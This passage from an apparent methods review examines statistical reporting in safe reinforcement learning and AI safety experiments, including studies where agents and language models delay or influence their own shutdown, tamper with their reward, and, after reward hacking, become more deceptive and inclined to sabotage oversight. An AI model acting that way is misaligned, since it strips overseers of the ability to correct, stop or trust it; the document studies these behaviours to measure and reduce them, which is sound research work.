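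Failing the test doesn't show harm either. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of language-model agents that must follow rules, set the largest acceptable loss of task reward at 0.10 beforehand. Four of its six comparisons failed, only because their intervals were wider than this margin. Two repetitions of one configuration changed the reward by −0.133 and +0.133, so 15 tasks were clearly too few. The study counts tasks as its independent units because its 90 paired runs reuse the same 15 tasks.

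The margin needs a justification that doesn't depend on the results, because someone who has already seen the 4.9 can find reasons for a margin of 5. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), which trains image generators, sets its margin at half the improvement that an established treatment achieves, with a minimum of two standard errors. It also calculates how small the margin could be before a conclusion changes. In one setting, non-inferiority held only if the margin was at least 39.6% of the established treatment's improvement.

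A margin equal to half of an improvement can be too wide for safety. If an established penalty reduces cost from 60 to 20, the margin is 20, so a new method with a cost of 35 could pass despite a limit of 25. A minimum based on the standard error also widens the margin when measurements are noisier, although the minimum had no effect in that study. A safety margin should be based on the distance between the baseline and the limit, or on the harm that extra cost represents.

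A new method can pass a comparison with an unsafe baseline and still be unsafe, so it should also pass the test against the limit. Comparing each version only with the previous one can also hide gradual deterioration. If the safety cost rises by 3 with each version, three updates raise it from 18 to 27, even though every step is within a margin of 5. Comparing every version with the original baseline avoids this.

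### Worst runs and tail costs

Yun and colleagues report three safety figures: the share of all episodes that were safe, the interquartile mean of the runs' safety rates, and the largest violation in any episode. For CPO on the lane-keeping task, the interquartile mean is 73.7%, which is 9.5 points above the overall share because it discards the worst runs. SAC-Lagrangian, another constrained baseline, was safe in only 30.0% of episodes, less than half CPO's share, but its largest violation was about one metre, compared with 77 metres for CPO.

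A common objection to reporting the worst run is that its cost tends to rise as researchers add runs. If costs are normally distributed with a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 5, the expected worst cost is 23.8 in five runs, 25.7 in ten and 27.3 in 20. With a limit of 25, the same method would typically pass with five runs and fail with ten, so judging methods by their worst run rewards researchers who train fewer agents.

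The objection is correct about comparisons between experiments of different sizes, and a simple calculation can fix that. With costs sorted from lowest to highest, the expected worst cost among $m$ runs drawn from the $n$ available is

$$\sum_{j=m}^{n} x_{(j)}\,\frac{\binom{j-1}{m-1}}{\binom{n}{m}}.$$

This gives 35.1 for three of A's five runs and 25.5 for B. A researcher could fairly compare these figures with the worst cost of a third method with only three runs.

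CVaR across runs is another option. It averages a fixed share of the distribution, so more runs make the estimate more accurate without changing the quantity it estimates. But if the share is the worst 5%, 20 runs put only one agent in the tail, and small samples tend to understate how bad the tail is. Unlike the worst run, the binomial bound becomes more favourable as safe runs accumulate.

A's run at 44 still proves that the method can produce such an agent, however many other runs there are, but not that A produces them more often than B. Chan and colleagues use permutation tests to compare tail measures. For the worst runs of A and B, this gives a one-sided p-value of 0.5, because the run at 44 has to belong to one method or the other. With five runs per method, one disastrous run is a reason to investigate and train more agents, but it doesn't show which method has the worse tail.

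### Violations during training

A trained agent's worst episode doesn't include the harm done during training. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost accumulated during training divided by the number of steps, alongside the final return and final cost. They insist that it cover everything the agent did in training, rather than separate test episodes.

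*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) reports the share of policy updates near the cost limit that violate it, because violations are most likely there. Since it estimates expected cost from samples, it uses a soft margin to decide whether an update counts as a violation. Any tolerance above the limit reduces false alarms but also leaves small real violations uncounted, so a paper should state the size of the tolerance.

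A total still doesn't show how the cost built up. In 2024, Eckel and colleagues introduced Expected Maximum Consecutive Cost steps (EMCC) to separate prolonged violations from occasional ones. Let $L$ be the length of the longest unbroken sequence of steps with a positive cost in an episode. EMCC is the average of that length over episodes:

$$\mathrm{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}[L].$$

They calculate it separately for the early, middle and late thirds of training, and give a CVaR version that averages only the longest sequences. Their comparison with the cost rate shows that the two measures capture different aspects of safety, but three runs per method provide weak evidence about which algorithm explores most safely.

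Three invented episodes illustrate the difference. All have a total cost of 20, within the limit of 25.

| Episode | Total cost | Longest unsafe sequence | Highest cost in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 separate steps with a cost of 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 consecutive steps with a cost of 1 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| One step with a cost of 20 | 20 | 1 | 20 |

Duration matters for hazards such as heat, where a long exposure does more damage than several short ones. For collisions, 20 separate impacts may be worse than one long scrape, in which case EMCC would rank them in the wrong order. EMCC also ignores the size of each cost, so it can't identify the third episode. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) addresses that case by constraining the highest cost along a trajectory.

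EMCC has two weaknesses. A single safe step in the middle of a long violation roughly halves the longest sequence, and doubling the number of control steps per second doubles it. EMCC therefore needs to be converted to seconds before comparing different simulators. Later studies don't appear to have adopted EMCC. Wagner and colleagues and Yun and colleagues, for example, report neither EMCC nor another measure of how long violations last.

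### Comparing return and cost together

The agent that Gros and colleagues tested on the grid almost never hit an obstacle, so it would have looked excellent on collision rate alone, but it reached the goal in only 49% of episodes. It often stood still until time ran out, so its episodes lasted 112 steps on average, out of a maximum of 144.

One way to compare methods on return and cost is Pareto dominance, where one method dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. This avoids deciding how much return a unit of cost is worth, but often neither method dominates. Ranking the methods that meet the cost limit by their return does produce a winner. However, if the limit is 25, a method with an average cost of 25.1 is excluded while one with 24.9 can come first, even if the difference is noise.

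Wagner and colleagues combine the measures in a "safe reward", which counts the return of an episode only if its cost was zero:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k\,\mathbf{1}[C_k = 0].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[C_k = 0]$ is 1 for a safe episode and 0 otherwise. The safe reward therefore counts only returns from safe episodes, and an agent that stands still gains nothing from its perfect safety. But high returns in safe episodes can still compensate for frequent violations. On the circle-driving task, TRPO-Lagrangian had a safe reward of 11 and the proposed method 7.5, although 19% of TRPO-Lagrangian's episodes were unsafe, compared with 1% for the proposed method.

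The measure also works badly when returns are negative, because replacing an unsafe episode's negative return with zero improves the score. On a task where a robot pushes a box, CPO's average return was −1.6, but its violations raised its safe reward to −1.2. Wagner and colleagues limit these problems by reporting the share of safe episodes beside the safe reward and marking negative values. They highlight the best safe reward only among methods with at least 50% safe episodes, which is a low threshold if a violation is catastrophic.

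Averages can also combine qualities that no single agent has. Suppose half of a method's runs have a return of 200 and a cost of 40, and the other half have a return and cost of zero. The average return of 100 and average cost of 20 make the method look useful and safe, but every agent is either dangerous or useless. A scatter plot with one point per run shows this. Researchers can also set a minimum return in advance and count the runs that meet both it and the cost limit. If ten out of ten runs do, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the method's success rate is 74%.

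To claim that a new method performs better without being less safe, a researcher can test for higher return and for non-inferior cost. Each test can use the 5% level because the claim requires both to succeed. But if each has 80% power and their results are independent, both succeed in only 64% of experiments, so the researcher should plan for more runs than either test needs alone.

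## Experiments on shutdown and reward tampering

Some unsafe behaviour, such as resisting being switched off or manipulating the signal an agent learns from, involves no collision or other event that a researcher could count as cost. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, published in 2017 by Leike, Martic and colleagues, introduced a set of small grid-based games that isolate such problems. Each game gives the agent a reward and keeps a separate performance score hidden from it, so researchers can see when an agent earns reward by behaving badly. Later studies of shutdown and tampering also use small grids, where training many agents takes little compute.

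### Agents that are neutral about shutdown

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained agents to collect coins in a grid. The agent shuts down after a set number of steps, but can delay this by pressing a button in the grid. An agent that only maximises coins learns to press the button whenever the extra steps bring more coins. A more capable agent with the same fixed preference might resist an early shutdown. Thornley and colleagues therefore want agents to choose at random how long to run, then collect as many coins as possible in that time.

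They measure the two aims separately. Let $p_l$ be the probability that the agent's run has length $l$, and let $V$ be the value of the coins it collects. Then

$$\text{NEUTRALITY} = -\sum_l p_l \log_2 p_l, \qquad \text{USEFULNESS} = \sum_l p_l\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[V \mid l]}{\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[V \mid l]}.$$

NEUTRALITY measures how unpredictable the agent's choice of length is, using Shannon entropy. With two lengths, it is 1 for a 50/50 choice and 0 if the agent always makes the same choice. USEFULNESS is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Suppose an agent can collect at most 2 coins in a short run and 4 in a long one. An agent that always presses the button and collects 4 has a USEFULNESS of 1 and a NEUTRALITY of 0. An agent that presses it half the time, but always collects 2, has a NEUTRALITY of 1 and a USEFULNESS of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5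 \times 0.5 = 0.75$.

To train for both, they make the reward shrink when the agent keeps choosing the same length. The agent plays a series of mini-episodes in the same grid, which together form a meta-episode. In mini-episode $i$, its reward is

$$\lambda^{\,a-(i-1)/k}\;\frac{v}{m},$$

where $v$ is the value of the coins collected, $m$ is the most it could have collected at that length, $k$ is the number of available lengths and $a$ is how often it has already chosen this one. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and two lengths, an agent that has made the same choice 31 times in a row has its next reward multiplied by $0.9^{15.5} \approx 0.20$ if it repeats that choice, and by about 5.1 if it switches. They call this reward DReST.

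Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, for 131,072 mini-episodes each. They evaluated every agent after every eighth meta-episode and smoothed the curves with a 20-point moving average, so each plotted point covers 160 of the 2,048 meta-episodes, or 7.8% of training. The grids are small enough that the two measures can be calculated exactly from an agent's action probabilities, which means all the variation comes from training.

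The preprint plots the 10th to 90th percentile range of the ten agents' scores and calls it an "80% confidence interval". This range shows how much the agents vary, not how uncertain their mean is. If scores were normally distributed, an 80% confidence interval for the mean of ten agents would extend about 0.44 standard deviations on either side, roughly a third as far as the plotted range. The label therefore makes the mean seem less certain than it is.

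With ten agents, a newly trained one would fall inside the 80% band only about 65% of the time. The band also leaves out the lowest and highest of the ten, so it can't show whether one agent ended with a fixed preference for late shutdown. The preprint's plots include a faint line for each agent, which is better evidence on that question. Thornley and colleagues published the study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in December 2025.

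### What an average entropy hides

NEUTRALITY is a property of one agent, so researchers have to combine it across agents. They can average the agents' entropies, or average the agents' choice probabilities and calculate the entropy of the result. The table shows both measures for four invented groups of eight agents.

| How the eight agents choose | Average of their entropies | Entropy of their average choice |
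|---|---|---|
| Each presses the button half the time | 1 | 1 |
| Four always press it, four never do | 0 | 1 |
| Each presses it 21.5% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Six press it half the time, two always do | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The entropy of the average choice can't distinguish the first group, in which every agent is neutral, from the second, in which none is. Averaging the entropies does separate them. In general,

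$$H(\bar{p}) \ge \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, $p_i$ is agent $i$'s distribution over lengths and $\bar{p}$ is the average distribution. The two sides are equal only if all the agents choose alike. The gap measures how much a person could learn about the time of shutdown from knowing which agent is running.

The average entropy can also hide differences between agents. The last two groups both score 0.75, but in one of them every agent is moderately random, and in the other a quarter of the agents have the fixed preference that training should have removed. Entropy doesn't show direction either, so an agent that delays shutdown 90% of the time scores the same 0.47 as one that delays it 10% of the time. A plot of each agent's probability of pressing the button would show both differences.

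### Deep networks on unfamiliar grids

The agents in the 2024 experiment stored their behaviour in a table, so they couldn't apply what they had learned to a new grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks instead and tested them on grids not used in training. They used PPO and A2C, another standard algorithm, with five seeds for each combination of algorithm and reward. Every run lasted 100 million steps, without early stopping. The table gives means and standard deviations across seeds for the results on the test grids.

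| Algorithm and reward | USEFULNESS | NEUTRALITY |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 ± 0.018 | 0.000 ± 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 ± 0.004 | 0.747 ± 0.009 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 ± 0.015 | 0.000 ± 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 ± 0.007 | 0.769 ± 0.015 |

The effect on NEUTRALITY is far larger than any plausible variation between seeds. But each agent's score is an average over many grids, so the small standard deviations don't show that each agent is neutral in every grid. A score of 0.747 could come from an agent that presses the button about 21% of the time in every grid, or from one that chooses evenly in three-quarters of the grids and always makes the same choice in the rest.

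DReST agents were also more useful than the ordinary agents on the test grids, which Cullen and colleagues had not expected. For PPO, Welch's test on the published figures gives a p-value below 0.001, and the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 0.05 to 0.10. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices prevent the agents from memorising the training grids. On the training grids, the ordinary agents were more useful than the DReST agents with PPO (0.947 against 0.886) but slightly less useful with A2C (0.911 against 0.921).

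Uneven tuning may account for part of this gain. The researchers tried 48 combinations of settings for PPO with DReST but only 18 for PPO with the ordinary reward, so DReST had more chances to find a good one. The fixed training length also matters, because the ordinary agents quickly overfitted to the training grids. Choosing checkpoints on separate validation grids might have saved better versions of these agents. But DReST agents were already ahead on the test grids within 10 million steps, so early stopping would be more likely to shrink the gap than to reverse it.

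A side experiment shows how much training length can affect the safety measure. Cullen and colleagues tested DReST agents after 20 million steps to see whether more varied training grids helped. The agents trained with PPO on the full set of grids can be compared with those from the main experiment.

| PPO with DReST | 20 million steps | 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| USEFULNESS, training grids | 0.771 | 0.886 |
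| USEFULNESS, test grids | 0.739 | 0.742 |
| NEUTRALITY, training grids | 0.804 | 0.845 |
| NEUTRALITY, test grids | 0.805 | 0.747 |

NEUTRALITY fell by 0.058 on the test grids but rose on the training grids, while USEFULNESS on the test grids barely changed. Someone who tracked only training NEUTRALITY or only test USEFULNESS would have missed the decline. The size of the fall is uncertain because the 20-million-step figures have no standard deviations, but the fall is more than six times the spread between seeds at the end of training. With A2C, NEUTRALITY on the test grids rose slightly, from 0.750 to 0.769.

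These comparisons are possible because Cullen and colleagues plot USEFULNESS on the test grids throughout training, although they write that they used the test set once, for final reporting. They chose their settings on separate validation grids, so the extra evaluations probably didn't inflate the results. They could more accurately have said that they never used the test grids to choose settings.

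The gain in USEFULNESS for A2C changed from 18% in the April 2026 version of the paper to 17% in the October version, although both means stayed the same. The ratio of the means is $0.742/0.635 \approx 1.17$, so the later figure is correct. Most of the standard deviations also grew by about 12%, probably because the later version divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which raises a standard deviation from five runs by 11.8%.

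### Language models and the order of the options

Cullen and colleagues also trained language models with DReST, and these results changed much more. In the April version, Llama-3.2-3B chose between options in written descriptions of the coin game. Its NEUTRALITY on new prompts was 0.966 ± 0.009 over five seeds (the discussion gives 0.962). The researchers then offered the models a way to influence the human who decides when to shut them down. Influencing the human raised the expected number of coins but lowered the number for any given shutdown time. Models trained with the ordinary reward took the offer 91% of the time, and DReST models took it 47% of the time.

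The second figure is hard to interpret because a model that picked between the two options at random would take the offer about 50% of the time. DReST rewards randomness, so the training may have made the model's choices noisier without changing how the model treats shutdown.

The July version used two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and Cullen and colleagues again found that DReST roughly halved the probability of influencing shutdown. They later discovered that some of their language-model results were partly due to the order of the options. In October, they reported new experiments on four models, in which the options were in random order and the models did some reasoning before each answer.

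Varying the order of the options can make a model's choices look random when they are not, just as pooling agents can. Suppose a model always picks the first option. If researchers ask each question four times with the short run first and four times with the long run first, the eight answers split evenly and the pooled entropy is 1, even though the entropy within each order is 0. In October, Cullen and colleagues checked for this by comparing entropy estimates from four answers in one order with estimates from four answers split between two orders. For DReST models, the one-order estimate was lower by at most 0.06, so option order accounted for almost none of the measured randomness.

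Estimating entropy from a few answers also biases the estimate downward. A model that chooses between two options with equal probability will often split eight answers five to three or six to two, so its estimated entropy averages only 0.90. With four answers, the average is 0.78. The October scores of 0.65 to 0.88 come from eight answers per prompt, so the highest is close to the average for a perfectly neutral model.

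For the October test, each model answered 500 prompts eight times. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each model gave something up to influence shutdown. The low-gain test used another 300 prompts, in which influencing shutdown improved the expected score only slightly.

| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Low-gain test, ordinary reward | Low-gain test, DReST |
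|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 ± 3.4 | 67.7 ± 3.5 | 70.9 ± 6.3 | 44.6 ± 3.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 ± 0.4 | 93.4 ± 1.8 | 90.7 ± 0.9 | 73.4 ± 3.9 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 ± 1.0 | 66.2 ± 6.8 | 75.7 ± 2.6 | 48.3 ± 7.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 ± 0.6 | 75.4 ± 2.1 | 92.9 ± 0.8 | 71.2 ± 2.4 |

The drop on the main test is now 5 to 20 percentage points, much less than the 44 points reported in April. The models and prompts both changed, so the two figures don't measure the same thing, but anyone who cites only the first version will overstate the effect.

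The statistical analysis is sound. Each seed provides 4,000 answers, but Cullen and colleagues apply Welch's test to the five seeds per reward rather than to the individual answers. Even for Gemma, which changed least, the published figures give a p-value of about 0.003.

The results are also stronger evidence than before against the objection about noise. DReST models still influenced shutdown in 95% to 100% of their answers when doing so would improve the score at a given shutdown time, but in only 3% to 8% when it would lower both that score and the expected score. A model that had merely become more random would have moved towards 50% in both cases.

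Cullen and colleagues add that on the low-gain test, DReST took Qwen3-14B and Granite below 50%, which noise alone couldn't do. This evidence is weaker. With five seeds, a t-test of Qwen3-14B's average against 50% gives a p-value of about 0.03, which would not be significant after correcting for testing four models. For Granite, the p-value is about 0.6. Cullen and colleagues also designed the test after noticing that the effect was largest when the gain was small, and they gave the new prompts to the same trained models, so the test provides little evidence about whether newly trained models would behave this way.

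Missing answers could also affect Granite's result. Cullen and colleagues exclude answers that were cut off before the model reached a decision, which made up as much as 12.3% of a trained Granite model's answers. In the worst case for DReST, all of its models' missing answers would have influenced shutdown and none of the ordinary models' missing answers would have. The rates would then be about 70% and 76%, so DReST would still be ahead, but by much less than 20 points.

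### A reward that agents can satisfy themselves

An agent can also go wrong by tampering with its reward, which researchers call wireheading when it stimulates the reward signal directly. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether a limit on the total reward prevents this. In the main task, an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It has three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need $h_k$ lies between 0 and 1, grows at every step and falls when the agent does the corresponding thing. The agent earns reward for reducing the total drive $D$:

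$$r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1}), \qquad D(h) = \sum_k h_k^2.$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, these rewards add up to $D(h_0) - D(h_T)$ because the terms in between cancel. Every need starts at 0.5, so the agent can collect at most $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$ from its needs. It gets a further reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal.

In half of the runs, the agent also had a tampering action that reset all its needs to zero. The best strategy for these agents is to use it once or twice and still go to the goal. In sample layouts, Metoyer found strategies of this kind that earn at least 1.46, about twice what an agent can earn without reaching the goal. Since solving the task earns more reward even when tampering is available, if these agents fail, the cause is what they learned.

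Metoyer trained PPO agents for two million steps with seeds 40 to 59, with and without the tampering action, in four settings. The settings differed in how much the needs grew per step and in whether PPO normalised its learning signal within each small batch of data. A run counted as solved if its success rate during training averaged at least 90% over the final 10% of rows in its log. The table gives one-sided p-values.

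| Growth and normalisation | Solved without tampering action | Solved with it | Fisher's test | Matched test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160, on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | $1.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 1/160, off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | $7.3 \times 10^{-12}$ | $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 1/40, on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0.0006 | 0.003 |
| 1/40, off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | $7.3 \times 10^{-12}$ | $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |

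Metoyer used Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions and ignores the matching of seeds. The last column gives p-values recalculated with the exact form of McNemar's test for matched pairs. In the third setting, 11 seeds solved the task only without the tampering action, and one solved it only when the action was available. If both outcomes were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided in that direction would have probability $13/4096 \approx 0.003$. The matched p-values are larger, partly because 20 pairs can't give a one-sided value below $2^{-20}$, but the conclusion is the same in every setting.

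### What results for every seed let a reader check

The matched test is possible only because Metoyer reports the outcome of every seed. For runs with the tampering action, readers can also use the tables to check how much the 90% threshold matters. In the third setting, the only successful run with that action, seed 48, had a final success rate of 0.901, just above the threshold. The next best run reached 0.334, so any threshold between those two values gives the same count. A threshold above 0.901 would leave no successes and make tampering look worse. For runs without the tampering action, the tables give only each run's category, so repeating this check on the 11 successes would require the released data.

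The tables also show that the 80 runs with the tampering action are not independent. The paper summarises the four settings as 2 of 80 seeds solved with the action and 71 of 80 without it, but each setting uses the same 20 seeds. With the tampering action, seed 41 first reached the goal at step 6,288 in all four settings and seed 45 at step 4,432, so these runs evidently began identically. Both successes came from seed 48, which could be a 1 in 20 coincidence but is also what one would expect if some seeds give the agent a luckier start. The difference between 2 and 71 is far too large for this overlap to change the conclusion, though a confidence interval that assumes 80 independent runs could be too narrow. On a second task with 20 new seeds, the agent solved 0 of 20 with the tampering action and 20 of 20 without it.

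Whether the agents learned to tamper is less clear. Metoyer planned to count a run as tampering if the agent used the tampering action at least once per episode, and all 80 runs qualified. But episodes last over 600 steps when the agent never reaches the goal, and an agent acting at random would use the action about 91 times in 640 steps. Metoyer therefore prefers to measure the share of steps in which the agent used the action, which is 14.3% for a random agent. The median agent's share was below this in the two slow-growth settings (6.1% and 9.6%) and above it in the two fast-growth settings (27.0% and 18.9%).

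Entropy supports the more cautious description that most of these agents never learned the task and continued to act almost at random, which was enough to keep their needs low. The median entropies with the tampering action were 1.84 to 1.94, close to the $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$ of completely random behaviour with seven actions. High entropy is a sign of failure here but was the goal in the shutdown experiments, so its meaning depends on which choice the researcher measures.

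The averages come from the final 10% of the training log, but Metoyer also ran the saved final agents on 200 fixed layouts. For every seed, the share of tampering steps on those layouts was within 0.007 of the logged average, so the average describes the finished agents well on this measure.

An earlier evaluation program ran 16 copies of the game at once and kept the first episodes to finish. Successful episodes are short and failed ones run to the time limit, so the sample contained too many successes. When Metoyer gave each copy a fixed quota of episodes instead, three reported success rates fell from 0.845 to 0.787, from 0.714 to 0.653 and from 0.622 to 0.548. Any researcher who tests agents in parallel could make this mistake, and it would make agents look safer than they are whenever unsafe episodes last longer than safe ones.

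Metoyer wrote down predictions before each main round of experiments and reports all 94, of which 60 were correct. Because several predictions often concern the same result, the paper also groups them into 23 hypotheses, 14 of which the data supported. From the third round on, Metoyer recorded a digital fingerprint of each prediction file. Readers can use it to confirm that the released file is the one Metoyer fingerprinted, but they have to trust Metoyer for the date because no outside service recorded it.

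One correct prediction shows why significant results need to be checked against the underlying success rates. Without normalisation, no agent solved the task, either with the task reward alone or with the tampering action. Average success over training was still significantly higher with the task reward alone, at 2.5% compared with 2.2% (p = 0.005). Metoyer does not count this result as evidence.

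The most useful finding for a designer contradicted Metoyer's prediction. With normalisation and slow growth, Metoyer penalised the agents 0.1 for each use of the tampering action and expected about 3 of 20 to solve the task, but all 20 did. With a penalty of 0.01, only 3 had. Metoyer tested no penalty between the two, so the experiment identifies the penalty needed for the agents to solve the task only to within a factor of ten.

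## Repeated reinforcement learning of language models

Metoyer could train 80 agents with a tampering action because each had to learn only a small grid game. Training a large language model with reinforcement learning can take thousands of GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Researchers therefore train few models, often one per condition, and test each on hundreds or thousands of prompts. Cullen and colleagues trained five models per reward, more than in any experiment below.

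### One starting model and many prompts

Language-model runs usually start from the same pretrained model, so a seed changes less than it did in the Breakout experiment, where the starting weights caused the largest spread. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) used seeds that controlled only the order of the training questions and the random sampling of answers. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained models to write programs. Before one experiment, they put a model through two rounds of reinforcement learning, each followed by supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate examples). They did this only once and started every later run from the resulting model. Repeating the whole process would probably produce final models that differ more than those trained from that one starting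 point.

The variance formula for test episodes needs an extra term here, because every model answers the same prompts. If $n$ models each answer $m$ prompts $q$ times, and a run that scores above average does so by the same amount on every prompt, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{nmq},$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation between runs, $\sigma_p$ between prompts and $\sigma_a$ between repeated answers to one prompt. More prompts shrink the last two terms and more answers shrink only the last. An interval over one model's prompts or answers leaves out $\sigma_r$, so it describes only that model.

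Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, compared the error from the training seed with the error from the choice of test questions while teaching models to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration of a 35-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They put the error from the choice of questions at ±3.4 points, which is a standard error of about 1.7 if it is a 95% margin. Together, these give a single run's score a standard error of 4.7 points as an estimate of the method's average. Using ten times as many questions would lower that only to 4.4, while averaging the scores of three runs would lower it to 3.1.

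These three runs used supervised fine-tuning, so their spread may not apply to reinforcement learning. Three runs are also too few to estimate the spread precisely, and the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that they would need about 11 seeds per condition to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power. The same formula gives anywhere from 3 to about 400 seeds per condition across the interval for the standard deviation.

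Some other measures hardly changed between the three runs. The models always reasoned in Greek, and their median reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. The Greek result is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because a measure at its maximum has little room to vary. The share of answers without the required final line did vary, at 10%, 41% and 3%, with the highest value in the run that scored worst. Stability on one behaviour is therefore no evidence of stability on another, and a safety study needs to measure how much the behaviour it makes claims about varies between runs.

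### How often safety studies repeat their runs

Training a model to do one narrow thing badly can make it malicious on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced it with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on good or bad advice in several fields and plotted results from three seeds for each dataset. They then used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning model o3-mini, and a version of it without safety training, with graders that rewarded insecure code or wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance.

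They found significant misalignment in many of these areas after reinforcement learning, and more in the version without safety training. They report three seeds for the supervised experiments, but in describing the reinforcement learning experiments they don't state how many runs they trained for each combination, so a reader can't tell whether the behaviour would appear in every run.

The choice of checkpoint adds another uncertainty. Misalignment increased during training, but so did incoherent answers, so Wang and colleagues scored the latest checkpoint with less than 5% incoherent answers and less than 15% by a looser definition. This is a sensible way to exclude nonsense, but a run that becomes incoherent early is also scored early, before much misalignment has developed. Some of the measured difference in misalignment between two models could therefore come from when each became incoherent.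 Plotting misalignment against incoherence for every checkpoint would let readers compare the models at the same level of incoherence.

Wang and colleagues also studied models that had learned reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) on real coding tasks. These models became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. The summary of this result doesn't give the number of runs either. That omission matters more for the finding of no broad misalignment, because one deceptive model is enough to show that the training can produce deception. If there was only one run, and it stayed free of broad misalignment, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next run would develop it is 95%.

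Zheng and colleagues ran repeated experiments on a milder form of reward hacking. A program can pass small tests but be too slow for large ones, so a reward based on small tests encourages slow programs. They trained models with six rewards and evaluated every model on the full tests. Each reward counted either all tests or only those with inputs below a certain length, which ranged from 100 to a million characters. For three of the rewards, they trained models with three seeds at each of two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The table gives means and standard deviations across seeds for the larger model after 6,000 steps.

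| Outcome | Reward from inputs up to 1,000 characters | Reward from all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeded time or memory limit, hard problems | 17.3% ± 1.3 | 8.7% ± 0.9 |
| Wrong answer or crash, hard problems | 37.5% ± 0.7 | 49.0% ± 3.3 |
| Solved | 61.7% ± 0.5 | 61.6% ± 0.2 |

According to their caption, the solve rates also cover only hard problems, but the first column would then add up to more than 100%, so they probably cover the whole benchmark. The appendix also calls the looser reward "stricter filtering", which could lead a reader to read the result backwards.

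The looser reward produced more slow programs across seeds at both model sizes. For the larger model, Welch's test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.001 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 11 percentage points for the difference. Both results assume that scores are normally distributed. Without that assumption, an exact test with three separate runs per reward can't give a p-value below 0.10.

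Zheng and colleagues also let models use tools or work in a terminal, with only one run per reward, but the order of the results provides some of the evidence that repeats would have given. From the loosest reward to the strictest, the tool-using models exceeded the limits 140, 139, 126, 109, 99 and 89 times, and the terminal models 139, 131, 114, 89, 80 and 69 times. If the reward made no difference, six runs would have a 1 in 720 chance of falling in this order. The trend is good evidence that the reward matters, but it can't show how much two models trained with the same reward would differ.

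Kirouane and Petrocheilos used only one seed per reward in their reinforcement learning experiment, which compared three related rewards with a random reward as a control. The starting model left out the required final line in 24.1% of its answers. The three related rewards all gave credit for that line, and training with them reduced the omission rate to 2.5%, 5.6% and 2.8%, while training with the random reward left it at 22.1%. Because the three runs partly repeat one another, the improvement is convincing even though this rate had varied so much between the supervised runs.

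A smaller effect in the same experiment is less certain. One of the reward schemes also rewarded the model for obeying an instruction to reason in a language other than the question's. When told to reason in English about Greek questions, the model trained this way obeyed 53.9% of the time, compared with 44.1% for the random-reward model. Treating the 1,000 answers from each model as separate samples gives an interval of about 5 to 14 points for the difference, but that interval applies only to those two models. Two other models trained without this extra reward reached 48.8% and 45.9%, so the extra reward may not explain all of the increase. Before training, Kirouane and Petrocheilos had decided to call the behaviour trainable only if it rose by at least 15 points and reached 60%. They kept to that rule and describe their results as "existence proofs with a control".

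### A ranking that changes with training length

Jayadas and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They compared three rewards, with three seeds each. One reward gave credit only for an answer that matched the reference exactly. The other two gave partial credit for overlapping words, and one of these also gave a little credit for a wrong answer in the right format. The table shows the share of exact matches, averaged over seven sets of test questions, for the best checkpoint within each limit.

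| Reward | Seed 42, 180 steps | Seed 43, 180 steps | Seed 44, 180 steps | Seed 43, up to 230 steps | Seed 44, up to 312 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit and format | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.313 | 0.309 |
| Partial credit | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.291 | 0.352 |
| Exact match only | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.264 | 0.318 |

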